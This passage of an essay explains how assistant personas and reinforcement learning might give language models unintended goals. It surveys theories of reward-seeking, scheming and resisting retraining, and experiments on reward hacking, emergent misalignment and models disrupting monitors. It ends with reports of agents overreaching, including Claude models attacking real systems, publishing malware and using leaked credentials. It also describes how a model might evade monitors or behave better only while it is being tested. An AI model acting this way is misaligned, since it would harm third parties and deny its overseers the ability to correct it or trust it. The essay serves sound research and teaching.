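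One reader of the post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, so models that had merely become careless would have seemed to confirm it too. A co-author replied that the training examples did not look like ordinary carelessness, because every short completion contained a vulnerability. The co-author added that broadly malicious behaviour was still rare in these models, only more common than before. The reader had also asked for predictions made in advance, which still seems reasonable to me.

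If later training gives the Assistant a strong preference against helping with harmful requests, that preference is a standing goal. Based on this theory, Marks and colleagues expect it to lead to other preferences, such as not wanting to be retrained to comply. A developer can therefore give an assistant a reason to resist retraining by giving it good values.

### Traces of the original characters

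Some of the behavioural evidence is convincing because the behaviour is odd and developers had no obvious reason to train for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Both responses could plausibly come from a character based on people.

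Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, then let the model continue. The model gave its goal as making paperclips, the standard example in stories about AI takeover. This suggests that a model may draw on fiction when it has to supply a goal for an AI character. It does not show that Claude had a secret goal, because the opening sentence had already implied one.

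Studies of models' internal activations also suggest that the Assistant's traits draw on what the model learned from predicting human text. In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for holding back one's true thoughts was active both when the Assistant withheld information and in stories about characters who hid their feelings. In Claude 3 Sonnet, injecting a feature for flattery, secrecy or sarcasm produced that trait in the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for four character traits in OLMo-3's activations within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Later training changed how strongly the model expressed the traits but did not erase the directions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detected emotion in text equally well in models with and without later training.

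*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that later training gives models the ability to recognise when they are producing their own text, which models with only pretraining lack. It interprets this as the models recognising the Assistant, which fits the persona account. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look too favourable to their theory.

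### Human drives and human restraint

If the Assistant is built from human text, it may have human drives. Bengio and colleagues argue that because people are agents, a model that imitates them also picks up their goals. Even when the prompt doesn't mention a goal, the model may infer one from the kind of person it is imitating, and then write what that person would say or do. Many people in an AI's position would want more freedom and would try to avoid being switched off.

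In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified, and they consider imitation one of its sources. *Goals Without Authors*, from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, contrasts this with the explicit agency that a scaffold provides. Reading the code reveals the scaffold's loop but not a drive the model picked up by imitation.

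An AI trained to imitate people would not necessarily be limited to human abilities. It learns from almost everything people have written rather than from one person, and many copies can work at once and share what they find. Bengio and colleagues therefore worry that even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities.

The reply is that human text also shows restraint. People keep promises when nobody is checking, feel guilty about lying, and mostly do not try to seize power. A model that predicts people well has to represent this restraint along with their ambition, and later training can select a character with strong restraint. Michael Cohen, who co-wrote both papers with Bengio, also wrote *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* (2025) with Marcus Hutter.

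I find the reply more convincing for some drives than for others. Human writing describes many people who refuse to cheat a friend but few who are content to be switched off or rewritten. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this gap and want developers to add stories about AI systems with the missing traits to the training text. In one experiment they cite, adding descriptions of well-behaved AI during pretraining made the assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* proposes shaping the assistant's character from the start of pretraining, because a character assembled later from fragments of many speakers may include values nobody intended.

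Human restraint also developed among people of roughly equal power, who could punish one another. No one has ever had a million copies of themselves, so a model has to extrapolate from human text how a decent person would behave in that position.

### Whether all the goals belong to the persona

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas explain much of how current assistants behave, but they are unsure whether personas explain everything, because some goals might belong to the network that produces the persona. They describe several possibilities along a range.

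| View | Where the goals are | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only in the characters; the network just runs the simulation | Anyone who fully understood the Assistant would never be surprised by its goals |
| Router | Partly in a simple mechanism that switches between characters | Each passage sounds like some character, but the switching serves an aim that training rewarded |
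| Actor or author | In another character who plays the Assistant, or in the story around it | Surprises follow human motives or familiar plots, such as a good character's corruption |
| Masked shoggoth | In the network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons | In unusual situations, the network could drop the character and pursue alien goals |

The shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which people in the field often draw wearing a smiling mask.

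A router, which switches between characters, could make a system behave as if it had a goal that none of its characters has. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch to a livelier character, even though no character has the goal of keeping the user engaged. A router could also deceive users without any character lying. If a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and training teaches it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to have Alice lie or to switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. A lie detector that works on Alice might not flag Bob's answer.

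In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Marks and colleagues, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not writing. The model continued a passage in which the user tosses a coin. Heads means the Assistant will solve a problem about dice, and tails means it will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favored the outcome the Assistant would like across 50 versions of the test, whereas before later training it typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

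This counts against the strictest operating-system view, in which the network remains a pure predictor. It could mean that the network has acquired preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other voices. Another result counts against strong versions of the shoggoth view. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. If the network had goals of its own, one might expect some sign of them when the Assistant was absent.

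There are two main reasons to expect personas to account for most of a model's goals. Later training may teach the model little that is fundamentally new, and reusing an existing character is probably the easiest way for the model to learn the behavior being trained. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb into an arm, a wing and a flipper.

More RL could weaken both reasons. Starting from random settings, networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL alone, with no human games to imitate, so RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without any persona. More RL gives a language model more opportunity to develop something similar. This seems most likely on tasks for which no human character could serve as a model, such as interpreting streams of data from industrial sensors or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. Anthropic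 notes that this later stage of training grew substantially during 2025. By the end of that year, Marks and colleagues had not found their theory any worse at predicting behaviour, but they reported this as an impression rather than a measurement.

RL might also keep the Assistant but gradually distort it. In the forecast *AI 2027*, training on long tasks changes what the character's values mean, until "honest" allows convenient phrasing. The result would still come from a human-like persona, but it might no longer resemble anyone in the training text. Looking for the patterns that accompany human deception would then become a less and less reliable way to detect deception in the AI.

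## How reinforcement learning could produce unintended goals

Pretraining gives a model many human motives to imitate. Reinforcement learning (RL) can add motives that no one in the training text had, because it rewards results and strengthens whatever produced them.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a developer gives a model a programming problem and five tests that a correct program should pass. The model writes out its reasoning and then a program, one word fragment at a time. A computer runs the tests and returns a reward of 1 if the program passes them all and 0 if it fails any. Training then adjusts the model so that each fragment it chose becomes more likely, in proportion to the reward.

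Let θ stand for the network's adjustable numbers and π(a | s) for the probability that the network gives to action *a* in situation *s*. The simplest rule of this kind, the policy gradient, changes θ by

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s).

The last term is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the action's log probability fastest. The learning rate α sets the general size of the steps. G is the return, the total reward from that action onwards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives the return for an action at time *t* as

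Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r* is the reward at each time and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an attempt. If γ is 1, every word fragment in a successful attempt then gets equal credit, including those that contributed nothing. Developers usually subtract the average score from G, so that attempts that do worse than average become less likely.

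Suppose the model initially solves the problem properly 90% of the time and cheats the other 10%, by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the network has one adjustable number for each approach, and that the difference between the two numbers equals the logarithm of the odds. If the model cheats once and receives a reward of 1, an update with a learning rate of 0.5 raises its chance of cheating next time from 10% to 21%. Real updates are much smaller, but a training run contains many of them.

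The reward formula does not include the model's reasons, so a model that prints the expected answers because it misread the request gets the same reward as one that prints them to get a high score.

### A toy model of selection

Over many updates, small differences in reward add up. Imagine that "solve the problem" earns 0.6 on average and "make the tests pass" earns 0.8, because it also succeeds when a test is wrong or the problem is too hard. "Make the tests pass" starts with a 10% share of the attempts. In each round, a pattern's share grows in proportion to its reward:

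new share = old share × its reward ÷ average reward.

The average reward in the first round is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62, so the share of "make the tests pass" rises to 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.62, or about 13%. The ratio of its share to that of "solve the problem" grows by a third every round. Its share reaches about 66% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty, although nobody wanted the change.

If better tests cut the reward for "make the tests pass" to 0.6, its share would stay at 10%. If penalties for detected cheating cut the reward to 0.5, its share would fall below 2% in ten rounds.

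Among other simplifications, the toy example gives both patterns fixed rewards, while real models get better at whatever they practise. A pattern that the model never tries cannot grow, which is probably why many current models finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward. Under the policy-gradient rule, a rare pattern also grows more slowly than in the toy example, because the model seldom tries it. The strategies a model happens to explore first can therefore affect which solution it learns, a rich-get-richer effect described in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic.

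The toy example also tracks only what the model does, not why. Making the tests pass could be a habit, a goal limited to the current program, or a step towards something the model pursues across all its tasks.

### What training leaves behind

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered the possibility that training produces a network that does its own search. Such a network, which they called a mesa-optimiser, compares possible plans and picks the one that scores best on an objective represented inside it. Training selects networks for the reward their behaviour earns, not for their objectives, so this objective could differ from the one the developers had in mind. In the most worrying case, the network has a long-term objective, understands that training could change it, and behaves well during training to protect it.

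Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that an objective inside a network would have such dramatic effects. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, then picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. As the system considers more plans, it will find ones that exploit quirks in the second network, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than a plan to blackmail the administrator. The example is a good reason not to assume that an inner score works like a human desire. It is less reassuring about a system that can predict the real consequences of its plans and so could tell which ones would actually prevent lawsuits.

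A learned goal can also go wrong without any internal search. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles but headed for the right-hand end, often ignoring the coin. The reward had been correct on every training level, but the agent would have received it whether it had learned to get the coin or to go right. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it is the same mistake as learning to book whatever flight is at the top of the list. The mistaken goal was harmless here and did not extend beyond the end of the level.

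Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, which need not include a desire for reward. In Turner's example, someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". It strengthens "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if the person was thinking that. Likewise, if a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, the robot develops habits of noticing and grabbing trash. It may later discover what the button does, but it has no trained habit of seeking button presses. If it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

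Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the maze, training equally favours seeking reward, the object and red things. Like Soares, Turner notes that humans did not come to want what evolution selected them for.

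Turner's account fits agents trained from scratch better than it fits language models, and Turner says in the essay that he had not analysed the effect of pretraining. A language model has read about rewards and graders before RL begins, so a thought such as "the grader will only check these five cases" can occur early in training, and RL can strengthen it whenever it leads to success. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that RL will not produce it spontaneously.

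Turner also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means obtaining a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A model that prints the expected answers instead of computing them has hacked its reward, but reward itself may not be one of its goals. A reward-seeker in Turner's sense would reliably choose the reward over completing the task if it could have only one.

### Motives that earn the same reward

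Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, combined these accounts into one framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They use "cognitive pattern" to mean any computation in the network that influences its actions. They expect training to favour a pattern if the actions it causes increase its own influence. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions because they are predicted to lead to some result. That result can be as small as closing every open bracket, so a network can have many motivations without having a goal in the ordinary sense.

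To compare motivations, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects. In simplified form, their graph for a coding agent is

actions → tests passed and grader's score → reward → influence after training → long-term results.

The grader is a second network that scores the program. "Influence after training" means that the pattern still affects what the AI does once people are using the AI. An analyst places a motivation on the graph and asks whether an AI that acted on that motivation would increase the pattern's influence after training.

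How an AI pursues an unintended goal can depend on what it is able to do. Suppose its goal is a high number in the log file where the developers record rewards, and training does not read this file. If the AI can edit the log, it can achieve its goal without gaining any influence. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the number in the log and the reward that training uses.

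Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible on this graph. A fitness-seeker aims at whatever gets its behaviour selected, or at something very close to it, such as reward. A schemer wants a long-term result and seeks influence to achieve it. The third kind is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, that together produce a high reward.

All three can produce the same programs in training, so developers cannot use reward to tell them apart. They can distinguish some of them with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

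| Motivation | Why it scores well in training | Likely response to an honest test | Likely behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | It wants the reward | Takes the reward | Probably acts much as it did in training |
| Influence-seeker | It wants to stay in use, and reward usually helps | Refuses, to avoid removal | Does what keeps it in use |
| Schemer | It needs to survive training to get what it wants later | Refuses, to avoid removal | Seeks long-term power |
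| Mixture of motives | Its motives cover the training tasks | Depends on the motives | Varies widely, and may not be very goal-directed |

Reward-seekers and influence-seekers are both fitness-seekers. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and the AI has some reason to doubt it, since the developers could stop the AI halfway and train against what it did.

The motivation that developers intend, such as following instructions, is missing from the table because it scores lower whenever the reward is flawed. For example, a model that programs honestly loses points on every faulty test. The intended motivation may still survive, because training rarely continues until only the best-scoring behaviour remains, and this motivation may start with a large advantage, as "solve the problem" did in the toy model. Developers can improve its chances by fixing the reward. They can also change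 the instructions to permit what the reward encourages, so that a model that exploits a faulty test is still following instructions.

### Which motives would win

When several motivations earn the same reward, other influences determine which one the AI develops. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences implicit priors, and they do not all lead to the same motivation.

A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its long-term goal. This reasoning takes extra computation and never changes what the schemer does in training, so training might remove it and leave a plain reward-seeker. Narrow motives need even less computation. A coding agent that likes to see tests pass, for example, doesn't need to think about training at all. However, narrow motives don't help with an unfamiliar kind of task, while a fitness-seeker or schemer can work out what would score well. Each new kind of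 task therefore strengthens the general motive. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument about variety into a mathematical model. It sorts every attempt into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't. The AI's skill at each approach improves separately with use, and what it learns on one task can carry over to similar tasks. With a single task, reasoning about the reward prevails if it starts out more effective or if the AI gets better at it fast enough to catch up. With many tasks, it has a further advantage, as long as it carries over at least as well as the tricks specific to each task.

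In the simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still win if training included more varied tasks. The boundary between winning and losing was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so multiplying the variety of tasks by a fixed factor roughly made up for reward-seeking starting out ten times rarer. These "scaling laws" come from assumed equations, and nobody has yet measured the quantities in a real training run. The model also assumes that getting better at the task does not improve attempts that involve reasoning about reward, which its creator considers unrealistic. A reader added that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, so being useful across tasks is not unique to reward-seeking.

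Developers keep adding new kinds of tasks to make their agents more broadly capable. If the prediction is right, these additions also make a general, unintended motive more likely.

### How far a fitness-seeker's goal reaches

A fitness-seeker has a standing goal, but that goal may concern only the near future. The reward-seeker people usually have in mind cares only about reward in the current episode, the set of actions that share a reward. If an episode lasts only as long as one programming problem, the AI has little time to take over anything, but if it regards its whole period of use as one episode, taking control of whatever assigns the reward becomes a much more plausible strategy.

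Training could also produce a shorter-term goal. Redwood Research describes an AI that cares only about the return on its current action. When the only reward comes at the end, this AI behaves exactly like one that cares about the whole episode. The two can behave differently if developers also score individual steps, and an AI that cares about one action at a time might find it harder to cooperate with itself on a long plan.

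If a reward-seeking model pursues only its own reward, a developer can use one copy to monitor another. The monitor will probably report misbehaviour, because its reward depends on the report and it gains nothing from the other copy's success. This stops working once the misbehaviour is too subtle for developers to recognise, since the monitor no longer expects a reward for reporting it.

Influence-seekers are harder to deal with because they will give up immediate reward to remain in use. Redwood Research warns that developers could create them by accident. A company that finds a reward-seeker and trains against the warning signs might get a model that follows instructions, but it might also get an influence-seeker, a schemer or a reward-seeker that no longer believes honest tests. A company that has fallen behind its competitors may not want to spend time checking which of these it has.

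### What the selection model omits

In the simple graph, a company runs RL and immediately releases the result. In practice, developers test a model, change the training and try again. This adds a second round of selection, which removes AIs that misbehave visibly and can favour those that misbehave only when nobody is looking.

The framework also assumes the AI is well informed about its situation. A schemer that can't reliably tell a test from a real opportunity may reveal itself, and training may then remove its motive. Training could also change an AI's beliefs instead of its motives. If an AI that wants to help keeps losing points for refusing to print expected answers, it may come to believe that its developers want it to print them. It would stop if someone convinced it otherwise, but an AI that wanted the points would continue.

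Mallen has since named reflection as the most important omission. An AI that thinks about its own motives may revise them, and Mallen thinks this could matter more than anything in the graph. AIs that share notes or a long-term memory could also pass motives to one another after training ends, much as people get many of their aims from their culture. The framework would also be much less useful if each update depended heavily on the ones before it, or if future AI systems designed their successors in fine detail, so it best suits systems built much as they are today.

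### The counting argument

Mallen and Shlegeris also list the large number of possible schemers as a reason to expect training to produce one. Joe Carlsmith's long report on scheming sets out a strict and a looser form of this counting argument. An honest model needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any would give it a reason to behave well until training is over. In the strict form, training will probably produce a schemer because high-scoring schemers outnumber high-scoring non-schemers. Carlsmith puts more weight on the looser form, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously unless something about training prevents it.

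Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets the 992 right can give any answers to the rest, so nearly all such functions are useless at addition, yet trained networks do get new problems right.

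Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Some such solutions are close to good ones, but ordinary training on the same data did not produce them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

Belrose and Pope think both arguments go wrong by giving every possibility the same probability, because the result then depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius,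 and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure, and for AI goals the procedure is training.

Belrose and Pope deny that a network has a separate part that holds a goal, which training selects from a list of candidates. Like Dennett, they treat goals as a way to describe patterns of behaviour. They estimate a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming will arise spontaneously.

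Hubinger answered that they should have counted the possible settings of a network, since those are what training adjusts. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Suppose that every program must fill 30 bits of memory. A function that needs only 20 bits leaves ten free to take any value, so 1,024 different programs compute it. Only one program computes a function that needs all 30 bits. Addition is far simpler than a list of arbitrary answers, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

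The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the case for schemers still holds after the correction, because it takes less information to specify "pursue some goal or other" than to specify "be helpful". Unlike a network that has merely memorised its training data, a schemer also gives good answers to new problems, so success on new problems is strong evidence against memorising but weak evidence against scheming.

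The same difference limits what we can learn from CoinRun. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the agent's mistake, even though countless strange rules would also have fit those levels. So varied training can evidently determine which goal an agent learns in a simple game. But a schemer that understood its situation would have collected the coin wherever it was during training, whatever its real goal.

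Hubinger's correction makes the argument depend on which kinds of reasoning are easy for a network to learn, rather than on the number of possible goals, and nobody knows this well enough to calculate a probability. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, which somewhat favours honest models. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually as their inputs change, while a scheming model has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can escape.

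*Counting arguments in AI safety* uses evolution to show how counting possible outcomes can lead to a wrong prediction. Of all the possible strings of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, the vast majority might produce one without legs. Yet clever animals often have legs, because evolution favours traits that help an animal survive.

Counting arguments therefore give some reason to take scheming seriously but can't show that it is likely. Refuting the strict version doesn't show that the probability of scheming is as low as 0.1% either, because that would require confidence that training works against schemers. There is still little evidence on whether it does, and much of that evidence comes from networks that could not have schemed even if training had favoured it.

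## What experiments on trained language models have found

Researchers need experiments to find out which of the goals suggested by theory actually result from training. Some have trained language models on tasks where cheating earns a high reward, then looked for changes in how the models behave elsewhere. Others have measured how consistently models pursue the goals they already have. So far, researchers have learned much more about task goals than about standing goals.

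### What would count as evidence

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned that research on whether AI systems scheme could repeat the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. Researchers then were too ready to see human traits in apes, relied heavily on anecdotes and had no strong theory to test. In one project, the psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim seemed to form sentences, but when Terrace studied the recordings, he found that Nim was often copying signs a teacher had just made.

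Several explanations are possible when a model switches off its monitoring program during a test. The model may have a goal that monitoring threatens, or it may be playing a role familiar from fiction or following a hint in the prompt. It may have inferred that the setting is artificial and that nothing real is at stake, or it may have misunderstood the task and switched off the wrong program. Comparisons can help rule out some of these explanations, for example by giving the same test to a copy of the model without the training suspected of causing the behaviour.

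### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

There is good evidence that RL makes models more likely to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared models on identical tasks and found that those trained with RL hacked rewards substantially more often. Its strongest evidence came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL but without the usual fine-tuning on examples. More RL does not necessarily fix the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put models in simple grid worlds where the reward only roughly matched what the designers wanted, and RL did not correct the resulting failures.

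A habit of cheating on programming tests would matter much more if it changed what a model did in other situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that fine-tuning on examples can cause such a change. But in that kind of fine-tuning the model imitates bad behaviour that somebody else wrote, whereas in RL it finds the behaviour through its own attempts.

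In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same effect in RL, using programming tasks from the company's real training. They first told the model about some ways to cheat on these tasks, either in the prompt or by training it on made-up documents. After RL had taught the model to cheat, it misbehaved on all six tests they gave it that had nothing to do with programming contests or scores, for example by cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging work. Training on the documents alone had not caused this. Preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, or telling it during RL that cheating was acceptable each reduced the effect.

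Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment exactly, because they had neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training tasks. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two Olmo 3 models (7 billion and 32 billion parameters) and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models (20 billion and 120 billion). The tasks were competition programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and the researchers left three ways to cheat.

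In one version, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most of the training settings. In the other version, the prompt did not mention cheating, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that described the cheats. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, and neither GPT-OSS model did.

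Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The researchers trained each Olmo model twice with the documents, changing only the random seed, and got the following rates of misaligned responses.

| Model and run | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
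| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the effect comes from a single test, and even on that test the rate varies from 15% to 65%. A model with a general wish to do harm would presumably show it on more than one test.

Comparisons with other models weaken the result further. Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same problems with the cheats disabled. The 32-billion-parameter model that cheated was significantly more misaligned than the one trained without cheats. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because its counterpart had also become slightly more misaligned. In two of the four models, training on the documents about cheating raised misalignment before any RL, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. Some of the change may therefore come from training on the documents rather than from rewards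 for cheating. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt that described the cheats, the largest GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned.

Lack of ability had also inflated some misalignment scores. The original graders, which Anthropic had designed for Claude, sometimes marked gibberish, confusion or a simple "I do not have goals" as misaligned, so the team replaced them with a stricter grader that looked for clear signs such as deliberate harm or power-seeking. Artificial settings may have lowered scores. One of the more misaligned models misbehaved less when its prompt said that it was being evaluated, and this reduced misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically. The samples were small, but they suggest that a model can recognise a test and behave better because of it.

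### A collection of tricks or a drive for reward

A model that cheats on a programming problem is still pursuing a task goal, though a distorted one. It would have something closer to a standing goal if it looked for ways to raise its score on every task. Theories of fitness-seeking predict this when training includes many kinds of task, but the UK experiment had only three cheats, few enough to memorise. When one reader deleted a released model's reasoning before it wrote its answer, the model still cheated in all 20 attempts, which looks more like a habit than a plan to get reward.

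In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov tried to make memorising harder by training GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, in varied programming environments where no single trick was supposed to work everywhere. They gave the models no documents or hints about cheating. Both models discovered how to cheat during reinforcement learning, and GPT-OSS often wrote a remark such as "let's cheat" before cheating.

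The models also cheated more in environments they had not trained in, such as games against a chess program and programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. In a new task about speeding up parallel calculations, they found a trick the researchers had not anticipated. Kimi never wrote that it was going to cheat, so the researchers would have missed much of the cheating if they had relied on the models' stated intentions.

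But the models did not search very hard, and often stopped after trying the first trick that occurred to them. In a maze task, a model could have searched the computer's files for the program that calculated its reward and exploited it. Models usually did not look, but the few times one found the program, it exploited it successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models probably learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. However, the models might have such a drive and be bad at finding new ways to get reward.

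They found almost no wider misalignment. Scores on the six tests from the Anthropic study were about zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The researchers then tried to produce misalignment by telling the models during RL that cheating was evil and that they must never do it. They thought a model that kept disobeying this order might come to see itself as bad. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again, and the models behaved no worse on the other tests.

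It is unclear why this differs so much from what Anthropic found. The two models can become broadly misaligned, since they did so when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples. The documents may matter if they teach a model to think of all cheating as one trait of a malicious character, which would fit the persona account. However, the models in the Anthropic study also became misaligned without documents, when the prompt described the cheats. Claude may have a more unified character than open models, so that a change in one situation spreads more easily to others. The open-model training may also have been too short or too narrow, as nearly all of it was programming.

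A reader of the paper said that several private attempts to produce broad misalignment through RL had failed and so were never published. If so, the published studies make the effect look more reliable than it is. Anthropic's result is still important because the company used tasks from real training, but so far it shows only that RL can cause broad misalignment, not how often it does.

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* reports that using RL to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including ones far from the training scenarios. Developers who worry that RL will give a model standing goals may therefore be able to use RL to make those goals better.

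### Selfishness learned from one game

A 2025 study tested whether a model would carry a preference from one game to another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Under the usual scoring, each gets 3 points if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds against someone who always cooperates, a player earns 30 points by cooperating every time and 50 by defecting every time.

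In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used RL to maximise a model's score in repeated rounds against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then gave it three tests that were not part of training: the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division; Social Value Orientation, a measure of how someone would share resources with another person; and a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure narcissism. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the same model before RL.

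This result comes closer to showing a standing goal than most of the cheating experiments do. Nobody told the model to be selfish in the new tests, and its preference lasted from one task to the next. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the selfishness, because the model had been more generous before training and dividing money takes little skill.

There are two other good explanations, though. The first two tests also involve dividing payoffs, so the model may have treated them as more games in which to maximize its score, which would mean it misunderstood the task rather than acquired a lasting concern for itself. The questionnaire looks less like a game, but it asks the model to describe itself, and a model that has repeatedly exploited a cooperative partner may answer as a selfish character would. A good way to separate these explanations would be to give the trained model ordinary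 work in which selfishness would harm the user and nobody mentions points. Even a consistently selfish model might not care about anything beyond the current conversation or try to keep its preferences from being changed.

### Agents that overreach

Most evidence from models in everyday use comes from system cards, the reports developers publish about how they tested a new model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. In its later card for Mythos 5.1, the company reported overreaching in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and judged that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception, but its monitoring could have missed cases.

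GPT-6 Astra had no failures in OpenAI's test of overreaching, but it did less well in a broader simulation. OpenAI found that Astra still received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol over more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that the UK AI Security Institute had also seen Astra misbehave. The institute added that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, so it might act differently in the real world. But the institute also noted that models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before misbehaving.

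In four incidents at Anthropic, Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target's computer. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to get into a security company's database.

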